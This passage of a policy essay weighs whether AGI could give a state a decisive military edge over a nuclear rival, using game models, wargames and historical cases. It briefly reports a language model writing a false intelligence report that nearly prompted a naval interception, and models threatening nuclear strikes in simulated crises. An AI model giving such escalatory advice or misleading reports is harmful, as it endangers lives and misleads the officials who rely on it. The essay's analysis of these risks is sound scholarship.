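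Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success. A first strike happens once, involves thousands of uncertain steps and can't be realistically rehearsed. Fearon contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but can be tested. AGI might improve the simulations of a strike, but it would be very hard to tell whether the improved forecasts were more accurate or badly misleading.

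This is a good reason for a careful leader not to attack, but people sometimes trust AI too much. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, describes an incident uncovered by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The case shows that an AI error can reach people who are ready to use force, but a president might be less trusting when deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack, which is a far bigger decision than stopping a ship.

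Keeping a person in charge of the launch doesn't solve this problem, because AI can still shape the information and advice that person relies on. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing nuclear launches (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). But Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that during a crisis, present systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

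AI models might give aggressive advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises, and they threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the simulations, according to the college's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Newer models have since overtaken all three. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. A model's behavior in a game is weak evidence about what a government would do, but it is a reason not to assume that AI advisers will be cautious.

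### Would fear of losing make them gamble?

A leader who doubts that an attack would succeed might still gamble if losing the AI race seemed worse. *Strategic Preemption* formalizes this worry as a race to deploy AGI in which the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of ruining both countries, in which case each loses 1,000. Otherwise, the country that deploys it first gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If the rival is certain to deploy, the expected value of waiting is −500 and that of deploying first is −495. Deploying first would still be better by the same five points if ruin meant losing a million. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both sides deploy despite an expected loss.

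Retaliation for a nuclear strike works differently, because a government can avoid it by not striking. If the rival in the example with submarines and launchers retaliates whenever any of them survive, then, leaving aside any gains from victory, attacking is the better choice only if losing the AI race would be at least 78 percent as bad as the retaliation. Winter-Levy doubts that leaders would think losing was that bad, because they know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure what would happen if a rival won the race, or how bad it would be.

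Other game models leave more room for restraint. *Strategic Preemption* cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that both sides can stably hold back if the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. They modeled the choice before a race begins, while the "suicide region" arises during one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which cooperation produces the most growth but each side ends up sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the game less stable, while adding shared dangers that accumulate could make cooperation possible. None of these models can show how a real government would value the outcomes.

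Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Suppose a country would lose 60 units by striking first, because of retaliation, 100 if its rival struck first, and nothing if neither attacked. The country does better by striking only if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is above 60 percent. If AI reduced the loss from striking first to 20, that threshold would fall to 20 percent. The rival could work this out too, and would have more reason to strike before the country did. An ability to limit damage might therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it were too weak to justify a planned attack.

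The country that is behind might also attack to stop the leader from finishing. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival. Mueller points out that China's leaders might not want to stop an American project. They might expect to copy the technology and put it to better use, or doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built.

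### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has run crisis exercises called *Infinite Potential* to see how people might make such decisions. Girven, describing the program for RAND, reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours, which works out to about 13 players a session.

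*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players, led by a simulated national security adviser, have to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learn from US intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

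Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

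The exercises support Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI can be dangerous even if they are wrong. But the results don't prove that believing in a first-mover advantage made players more aggressive, since people who already favor tough policies may be more inclined to hold that belief. The players also risked nothing by recommending bold action, and a more aggressive recommendation is not necessarily a nuclear strike.

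The players had trouble judging whether the technical claims in the scenario were true. They wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. A real government that couldn't do this might have to choose between a drastic response and a slow one before it knew whether the threat was real.

### Winning by threat

Some proponents argue that the leading state wouldn't need to strike. A rival that believed its nuclear forces were vulnerable might give in. The leader might also coerce a rival with economic pressure, information operations or cyberattacks, without attacking the rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could produce new forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons.

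The skeptics reply that such contests work like Fearon's auction and depend on what Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves". The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington has limited leverage over anything Moscow considers vital, as is also the case with North Korea. Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations to coerce nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

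Resolve matters because a target compares the threat with what it would have to give up:

chance that the threat is real × cost of the attack > cost of giving in

The target gives in if it expects to lose more by resisting than by conceding. Suppose it would lose 1,000 in an attack, and it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leading state would attack if it resisted. Its expected loss from resisting is 50, so it would concede a disputed island worth 30 but not the survival of its government, worth 500. To win the larger concession, the leading state would have to convince the target that the chance of an attack was over 50 percent.

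AI could make such a threat more believable by reducing the damage the target could do in retaliation, so damage limitation matters for coercion as well as war. But the target can also raise the danger for the leading state. Fearon argues that a country facing a demand it considers intolerable could threaten to use a few nuclear weapons, or use them, without trying to win the war. North Korea's Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

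The skeptics' argument is weaker against a series of small demands like those in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. It also assumes that the target's threat to retaliate remains credible. If the target privately believed that almost none of its weapons would survive, its resolve might not last.

### Precautions that make war more likely

A government that doubts its weapons would survive can protect them, but many of the available measures make an accident or a misunderstanding more likely. Some of these come from Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and others from Fearon:

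| Precaution | How it protects the deterrent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driving launchers faster | They are harder to track | Crews have more accidents |
| Sending fewer signals | The rival has less to intercept | Leaders and crews have less chance to correct a mistake |
| Letting lower-ranking officers authorize a launch | The country can retaliate after losing its leaders or communications | An officer launches by mistake or without permission |
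| Attacking satellites in a crisis | The rival loses sight of the launchers | The rival thinks a nuclear attack has begun |
| Hiding weapons inside the rival's territory | They don't have to get past missile defenses | The rival finds one |

Small risks can accumulate quickly when a government delegates launch authority. Suppose 50 officers could each launch a weapon, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. The chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 0.5 percent a year and almost 10 percent over 20 years. A frightened government might adopt such a policy even if Fearon is right that a planned first strike is unlikely, in which case the policy could add more danger than it removes.

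Nuclear war could therefore become more likely even if deterrence held, in the sense that nobody could safely launch a first strike. The major powers are already reacting to perceived weaknesses of this kind, though not only because of AI. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are trying to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons and smaller ones meant for regional wars.

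Other precautions carry less risk. A country can keep more submarines at sea or add independent communication channels without giving anyone new authority to launch. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of relying on winning the race. That would give its leaders less reason to strike early. But these measures take time, and a government that believed it had only weeks before losing its deterrent would be more tempted to delegate launch authority, which it could do in a day.

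## Whether past wars and technologies are a guide

Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so both sides argue from older cases. Proponents cite a war that an army with better weapons won in days. Skeptics cite wars that better-armed countries lost, a nuclear monopoly that the United States never used for conquest, and inventions that took decades to spread.

A past war or technology is a useful guide only if it resembles a contest over AGI in the ways that decided the outcome. The four that matter most are how large the gap between the sides was, whether the weaker side could badly hurt the stronger one, what the stronger side wanted, and who had to learn to use the new technology.

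### The 1991 Gulf War

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. It had roughly as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops to dislodge an entrenched defender, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts coalition losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

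Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike weapons.

The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that troop numbers and trenches can be of little help against a better-equipped army. But technology probably explains only part of the result. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and coalition crews were much better trained than Iraqi ones.

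A gap that size would also require a long lead in AI. If weapons research went ten times as fast as it used to, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects, a country would need a two-year lead in AI to get 20 years ahead in weapons. A seven-month lead would put it about six years ahead. For seven months to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to go about 34 times as fast. The coalition also had its better weapons in service already, whereas a country leading in AI would still have to turn its research into weapons its forces could use.

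In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to drive it out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war therefore supports the proponents on conventional war, but it offers little evidence about whether a country could disarm or rule a nuclear rival.

Aschenbrenner's other example, an Iranian attack on Israel, has the same limitation. Iran launched about 300 missiles, and Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99 percent of them, which would leave about three. Israel could easily withstand three conventional warheads, but three nuclear ones could have destroyed its largest cities.

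### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a preemptive nuclear strike and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

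This is weaker evidence for the skeptics than it looks, because the monopoly was not a decisive advantage. The United States had few bombs at first and would have had to deliver them by propeller aircraft, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. Leaders who held back when an attack might have failed might not have done so if they had been confident of success. The moral objections might also be weaker in future. Using the bomb meant killing huge numbers of civilians, whereas a government that could disable a rival's missiles without killing anyone could justify doing so more easily.

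Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years and predicts that competitors will replicate AGI too. But four years is almost seven times as long as a seven-month lead, and a short monopoly is reassuring only if little changes during it. If weapons research went ten times as fast, a country four years ahead would gain 40 years of progress, which is more than the coalition had over Iraq.

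Aschenbrenner also treats nuclear weapons as a precedent. In *Situational Awareness*, the United States would use its lead in AI to enforce safety norms, just as it once offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons. The timing doesn't fit very well. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries had the bomb. Washington and Moscow negotiated the treaty together, so it looks more like a bargain between rivals than rules imposed by a winner.

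### Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq

The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars. Weisiger adds that a lack of military power does not explain why it failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. In a more recent example of the gap between military and political success, the 2026 strikes on Iran hit thousands of targets without ending the war.

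The wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam went wrong in different ways. American forces and their allies brought down the Taliban government in about two months in 2001 and the Iraqi government in about three weeks in 2003. The trouble came when the United States tried to build new governments. In Vietnam, the United States never overthrew the government in Hanoi, partly because it feared a war with China. China and the Soviet Union also kept North Vietnam supplied. A country with a decisive advantage over every rival might be able to stop such help.

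All three were also limited wars for the United States. Its economy is more than 1,000 times the size of Afghanistan's, but it spent only what its leaders thought the war was worth. A government has reason to keep fighting as long as

value of its aims × chance of achieving them > cost of continuing

A government that values its war aims at 50 and has a 40 percent chance of achieving them has an expected benefit of 20. If the war costs 30, the government should withdraw. If AI cut the cost to 5, the government would have reason to keep fighting, but it would still fail 60 percent of the time. Reducing the cost of force makes a country more willing to fight without necessarily making the people it defeats easier to govern.

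AGI might also make it easier to occupy a defeated country. A common rule of thumb in American counterinsurgency planning is 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 residents. By that rule, an occupation of China would need about 28 million, which no country could send. Robots might make up the shortfall. Aschenbrenner worries that a dictator with superintelligence could keep power permanently by using robotic police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection, and an occupier could use the same methods abroad.

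Weisiger doubts that AI could win people over, arguing that no message would persuade citizens to act against their core interests, and that people who suspected every friendly message was AGI propaganda might resist more fiercely. Even if Weisiger is right, robots might be able to enforce obedience without winning any support, which would be enough for some conquerors.

Ruling other countries is also expensive. In an October 2026 Foreign Affairs article on AI and empire, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a coauthor of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that empires have more often worn themselves out by ruling than fallen to challengers, according to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They think a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments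 and generous social benefits. They note that in 2024 the United States spent more on interest ($881 billion) than on defense ($874 billion). Such budget limits would constrain a country much less if its economy were doubling every year or two, as proponents of the outgrowth argument expect.

A winner that did not want to govern its rival could destroy the rival's missiles and data centers, then watch to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Iraq after 1991 is the closest precedent. International inspectors dismantled its weapons programs, and American and British aircraft patrolled much of its airspace for years. This disarmament from a distance largely worked, and by 2003 Iraq had no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons left. But the United States could not be sure of that, and it invaded believing that Iraq still had one.

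The skeptics' cases are also all recent. The Conquistadors, the comparison used in *Superintelligence Strategy*, won political control of Mexico that Spain kept for 300 years. Steel, guns and horses were only part of the reason. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of the Aztec population. Still, anyone who argues from Vietnam and Afghanistan that military superiority doesn't bring political control has to explain why it so often did in earlier centuries. One answer is that the conquerors were willing to be far more brutal, and a future government might be too.

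### North Korea

North Korea has held out against the United States and South Korea despite their thousandfold advantage in wealth. Skeptics usually credit its nuclear weapons, but the United States had not invaded in the half century before North Korea first tested one in 2006. By then North Korea already had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. The case therefore supports the broader conclusion that a poor country can deter a rich one if it can do enough damage, with or without nuclear weapons.

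Wealth alone has not given the United States a reliable way to destroy North Korea's weapons. This doesn't show whether AGI could provide one, because proponents expect AGI to bring new technology as well as wealth. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is more relevant because it involved a new ability to find hidden weapons.

Washington may also have left North Korea alone partly because it had little to gain. A government that thought its survival depended on disarming a rival might accept more risk. North Korea is therefore a good guide to what happens while the weaker side can retaliate, but not to whether it will keep that ability. Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers it most likely that the weaker side can retaliate.

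### Electricity and the combustion engine

Skeptics also compare AI with inventions that had large effects, but only slowly. The comparison is central to *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay that Vandenbroeck reposted. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin showed that lightning was electricity, in 1799 Alessandro Volta invented the battery, and in the late 1880s Nikola Tesla developed alternating current, but most homes didn't have power outlets until many years later. No company or country captured the market or stopped others from innovating.

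The country that invents a technology doesn't always benefit most from it. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that excelled at production. The essay concludes that the United States should worry less about reaching AGI first and more about adopting the AI it already has.

Starting with Franklin makes electricity look slower than it was, because it counts more than a century of basic science. By that measure, AI has already had about 70 years, since research began in the 1950s. The essay also considered imminent superintelligence unlikely. That judgment looks much weaker after the progress of 2026, though the essay's argument about adoption could still be right.

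*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives a more careful account of electricity's effect on armed forces, starting with the dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884. Electricity played a notable role in World War I, about four decades after the dynamo, and its military uses kept spreading between the wars. Armies and navies used it for radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns.

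Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy, and the big gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many different uses and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. They expect AI to follow the same pattern.

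Ding and Dafoe's findings also support the proponents, because Russia did not catch up easily. In 1904 the Russian military became the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat. But Russia's electrical industry was too small for it to take full advantage of electricity, and its output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that countries behind in a general-purpose technology do not necessarily catch up, because their armed forces need engineers, factories and infrastructure from the civilian economy.

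That conflicts with the Asia Society's expectation that rivals will replicate AGI. A rival may copy a model quickly but still lack the industry to use it well. But China has plenty of industry, so it is not in Russia's position.

### Whether AGI breaks the pattern

Proponents respond to cases like electricity by arguing that people had to learn to use earlier inventions, whereas AGI could invent, build and operate new tools itself. Factory owners took decades to work out how to rearrange their machines around electric motors, but an AGI might design the new layout in an afternoon and direct the robots that built it.

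In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and criticize both optimists and pessimists for treating it like a separate species. Older inventions can't settle this disagreement about what AI will become, because none of them could do research.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a very capable AGI would have no military effect until someone connected it to hardware or infrastructure, because it is information technology. People also compared earlier information technologies to nuclear weapons, and scholars have found those comparisons misleading.

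But an attack can use the victim's own hardware. Dumbacher cites Stuxnet, a cyber operation that slowed Iran's nuclear program by sabotaging its centrifuges.

The reply is also stronger against some cases than others. It is strongest against electricity, where the delay came from people having to reorganize their work. It has some force against Afghanistan, where machines might have replaced soldiers and administrators. It has little force against the nuclear monopoly or North Korea, where the United States knew how to use its weapons but held back because of what might happen next.

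An AGI that operated its own weapons would also have weaknesses that its owner hadn't discovered. Weisiger notes that AI in 2025 could solve hard problems but then fail at basic reasoning, and expects the first military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. Models have improved greatly since then, but armies have usually learned the limits of new weapons by using them against opponents trying to defeat them. Practicing against another AI might replace some of that experience.

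### Homo habilis and the F-35

The boldest argument against using history is that AGI could create a military gap too large for any past war to be relevant. It came up in an online exchange about an essay that criticized Aschenbrenner's call to win the AGI race. The essay argued that most wars are limited, so political will often matters more than technology.

A reader replied that this depends on how far ahead the leader is. If AI produced progress that would otherwise take centuries, the leader might remotely shut down a rival's AI projects, weapons and power grid, and knock out all its officials at the same moment. Winning would take so little money and time, and so few lives, that political will would no longer matter. The reader compared the losing side to *Homo habilis*, a human ancestor that lived about two million years ago, trying to bring down an F-35 stealth fighter.

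The author agreed that the comparison would be apt if AI went from human-level to superintelligent very fast, armed forces adopted it exceptionally quickly, and expanding an attack cost almost nothing. The author doubted the third condition, but was not very confident, at least for the first couple of years after superintelligence arrived, because crippling a country like China would still require building huge numbers of drones or an expensive superweapon, as well as protecting every data center at home.

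The third condition separates the routes to victory. Disabling 100,000 targets would cost $100 billion if each took a $1 million drone, but $10 million if each took another copy of a program that costs $100 to run. At the lower price, a government might order the attack over a minor dispute. Hacking comes closest to meeting the condition, but cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society. Weisiger points out that Russia failed to do so in Ukraine, where it had every incentive to use all its cyber weapons. Russia did not have superhuman hackers, however, so its failure is not evidence about the limits of AI.

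The reader then suggested another way to meet the condition, in which even an early superintelligence might easily design self-replicating nanotechnology, spread it around the world within weeks and give its owner a way to switch off every human brain. The reader did not think this likely, but believed people underestimate how much a very intelligent system could do with existing data.

The comparison with *Homo habilis* assumes much of what it is meant to prove. *Homo habilis* could not hurt an F-35 pilot, whereas China has nuclear weapons and AI that is only months behind. An F-35 is also safe from stones only in flight. On the ground it needs fuel, mechanics and a runway, just as a superintelligence needs chips and electricity.

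### Which cases carry over

The table applies the four tests to each case, with a contest between the United States and China in the last row for comparison:

| Case | Size of the gap | Could the loser hurt the winner? | Winner's aim | Who had to adopt the technology | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War | 20 to 30 years in weapons | Very little | Free Kuwait | Trained soldiers | Proponents, on conventional war |
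| Nuclear monopoly | One new weapon, for four years | Yes, by invading Western Europe | Contain the Soviet Union | A small bomber force | Skeptics, weakly |
| Vietnam | Large | Its troops; China might have joined in | Preserve South Vietnam | Soldiers | Skeptics, on political will |
| Afghanistan and Iraq | Very large | Mostly its troops | Build friendly governments | Soldiers and officials | Skeptics, on political control |
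| Spain and the Aztecs | Large, made worse by disease | Very little | Conquer and rule | A small army with local allies | Proponents, on political control |
| North Korea | About 1,000-fold in wealth | Yes | Disarm it without a war | Not relevant | Skeptics, while retaliation is possible |
| Electricity | About 20 years between Britain and Russia | Not relevant | Not relevant | Whole industries and armed forces | Skeptics on speed; proponents on lasting leads |
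| *Homo habilis* and the F-35 | About two million years | No | Not specified | One trained pilot | Proponents, if the gap is that large |
| United States with AGI and China | Months in AI; unknown in weapons | Yes, unless AGI prevents it | Unknown | People, AI or both | Disputed |

No past case matches the last row on all four tests. The second test separates the cases most clearly. The stronger side held back when the weaker side could do terrible damage to it or its allies, as with the Soviet Union and North Korea. Otherwise, the stronger side usually won the battles, but its later success depended on its aims and how much it was willing to sacrifice.

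History therefore supports the skeptics as long as China can retaliate. If AGI took away that ability, the Gulf War would become a better guide to the fighting, and Afghanistan or Mexico would become a better guide to what came afterward. These cases can't justify a precise probability, because there are few of them and each side picked the ones that suited it.

Strategists can still learn from the Cold War even if it isn't an exact match for AGI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that strategic studies has produced nothing on AI as rich as its work on nuclear deterrence, and recommends using that older work with discernment. Ideas such as mutual vulnerability describe incentives, which could apply to AGI even if the weapons are completely different.

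### Whether AGI strategy is a kind of prophecy

Lindsay thinks much of the debate resembles religious belief about the end of the world, in which prophets announce that a godlike machine will arrive in 2027, the faithful will upload their minds to live forever, and everyone else will suffer the robot apocalypse. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly describes technology "prophets" who say superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it.

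One of Lindsay's more specific complaints is that people who warn about AGI often stand to gain from the warnings. AI companies need investment, and Morgan Stanley expects investment in American data centers to reach $3 trillion by 2029. Defense contractors can sell more weapons if officials fear that China will win the AGI race. Lindsay compares this to cybersecurity, where talk of catastrophic war has drawn attention away from everyday espionage.

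The other complaint is that the stories contradict themselves. Lindsay cites a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, which says that AI will be a key determinant of world order and is also a destabilizing force. Any conclusion follows logically from a contradiction, so a writer who accepts one can justify any prediction.

None of this shows that the proponents are wrong. A prediction that sounds like scripture can still come true. Aschenbrenner quotes Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", in which Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. Churchill was wrong about the size, but 21 years later a single bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make it false. The contradiction is also less clear than Lindsay suggests, because a technology could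 bring order under some conditions and chaos under others.

Ridicule of AGI warnings has also been a poor guide recently. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, notes that until recently strategists and military experts could laugh at people who gave them.

Lindsay argues that people will keep supplying the judgment in war because computers "don't give a damn". Even if that is true, a general could use software to disable a rival's radar whether or not the software cares who wins. Lindsay accepts that AI will outperform people at many specific tasks. A few of those tasks might be enough to give a country a large military advantage, even if AGI never arrives.

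The comparison with religion is most damaging when proponents rely on inventions that nobody can describe. *Situational Awareness* says the most important developments will be "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine", and mentions the possibility of remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. Nobody can check a claim about an unknown invention, whereas an engineer can check one about the range of a sonar or the cost of an interceptor. If proponents answer every objection about physics, factories or politics by saying that a superintelligence would find a way, no evidence could count against the theory. They can reasonably expect some surprises, since a century of research would surely produce them, but they can't assume that all of them will favor the attacker.

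## What observations should change each side's mind

Skeptics can also make their view impossible to refute by answering every advance in AI with another obstacle. Both sides could avoid this by saying beforehand what would surprise them, but few people in this debate have done so.

### What the authors say would change their minds

Among the specialists in deterrence, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have come closest to saying what would change their minds. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, and that governments should watch for one. Neither said how fast it would have to be or which signs governments should look for. Winter-Levy also expects testing, doctrine and politics to hold a state back even if the technology changes overnight, and thinks it's impossible to know for how long. So even an obvious fast takeoff might only partly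 change their views.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more explicit, though about AI's effects in general rather than war. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a late 2025 Asterisk essay written jointly with the *AI 2027* team, they doubt that AI doing its own research would lead to superintelligence, because they expect outside bottlenecks to remain. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start to improve itself. They also accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone deploys AI that does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

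In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines an exchange with a proponent. If AI could hack a rival's nuclear command network, he argues, the rival could disconnect it. If AI could instead brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, he isn't sure what anyone could do. If AI made missile defense perfect, the rival could smuggle in small nuclear devices the way traffickers smuggle drugs. And if AI could find all of those too, he replies, "That would really be something." Fearon compares the exchange to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

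Fearon doubts that such exchanges help make policy, since people can imagine threats without limit. But the exchanges show which capabilities would defeat his argument, and weaker versions of those capabilities would appear first. Researchers could test for these weaker versions, for example by checking whether AI can talk trained officials into breaking security rules.

Weisiger and Pimpale are on opposite sides, and neither names an observation that would change his mind, but their arguments imply some. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike as long as hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, launching them is easier than stopping them, and a single hit could do intolerable damage. The first two conditions are technical, so evidence could change whether they seem to hold, while the third depends on how much damage leaders are willing to accept.

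Pimpale makes the most testable forecast on the proponents' side. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. For that to happen, AI would have to automate most of the intellectual work in aerospace, and the savings would have to lower the price of satellites and interceptors. If AI were doing most of that work by 2035 and those prices had barely fallen, that would seriously weaken his argument.

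Some proponents have published numbers. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence (Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then. This evidence would concern only timing. The group also revises its dates every few months and explains why, so outsiders can see how it responds to evidence.

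### What makes an observation useful

An observation can help settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different results. It also has to arrive before the outcome is settled, while governments can still act on it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if proponents are right / chance if skeptics are right)

Suppose someone thinks the proponents have a 20 percent chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. A result that is four times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong changes the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent.

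If seeing a result would make someone more confident in a view, not seeing it should make them less confident. Suppose a result had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the proponents were right and a 20 percent chance if the skeptics were. If it doesn't appear, someone who had given the proponents a 20 percent chance of being right should lower that to about 6 percent. This is why it helps to write down the test and its deadline beforehand.

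Good evidence can widen a disagreement. Suppose a result is four times as likely if AGI would give one country a decisive military advantage as it is if AGI would not. That result would move a skeptic from 5 to 17 percent and a proponent from 60 to 86 percent. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 55 to almost 70 percentage points.

An observation can be evidence for one side even if neither side expected it. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave the research speed-up of late 2026 less than a 4 percent chance. If a skeptic would have given it 1 percent, the speed-up could still be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

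Two independent results of that strength would raise a probability of 20 percent to 80 percent. METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasts that draw on it would not be independent of each other.

### Why benchmark scores no longer separate the sides

In July 2025, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. According to an essay in Asterisk, both camps expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They think a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

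A high score is weak evidence for either view. If proponents gave a high score a 95 percent chance and skeptics gave it 85 percent, a reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the proponents were right should raise that to only about 22 percent after seeing one.

Failures at simple tasks also do little to settle the disagreement, because neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. AI solved long-standing open problems in mathematics well before then, which suggests that both groups underestimated it but doesn't show which is right about factories, armies or submarines.

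Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what benchmark scores mean. They think an AI could be superhuman at a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. *AI 2027* agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and it treats a few benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* explains why benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. They favor tasks that people can specify precisely and computers can grade, which makes AI look better than it is at messy work. They also give the AI little time and money, which can make it look worse than it is. The paper proposes testing AI on long, messy, real tasks and having people study a small number of attempts closely, through a project called CRUX. The military equivalent would be an exercise against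 a live opponent who is free to break the rules.

### What to watch

The table gives an indicator for each technical crux. The thresholds in the third and fourth columns are judgments, and reasonable people could set them higher or lower.

| Crux | Indicator | Should move skeptics (judgment) | Should move proponents (judgment) | Latest value | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Measured speed-up in AI progress | 3 times or more at two companies | Under 1.5 times through 2028, though AI does most of the research | About 1.9 times at Anthropic; Google reported no significant speed-up in October 2026 | Partly |
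| How long a lead lasts | Months of frontier lead | Over 12 months and growing | Under 6 months for two years after AI automates most AI research | 3 to 7 months | For released models |
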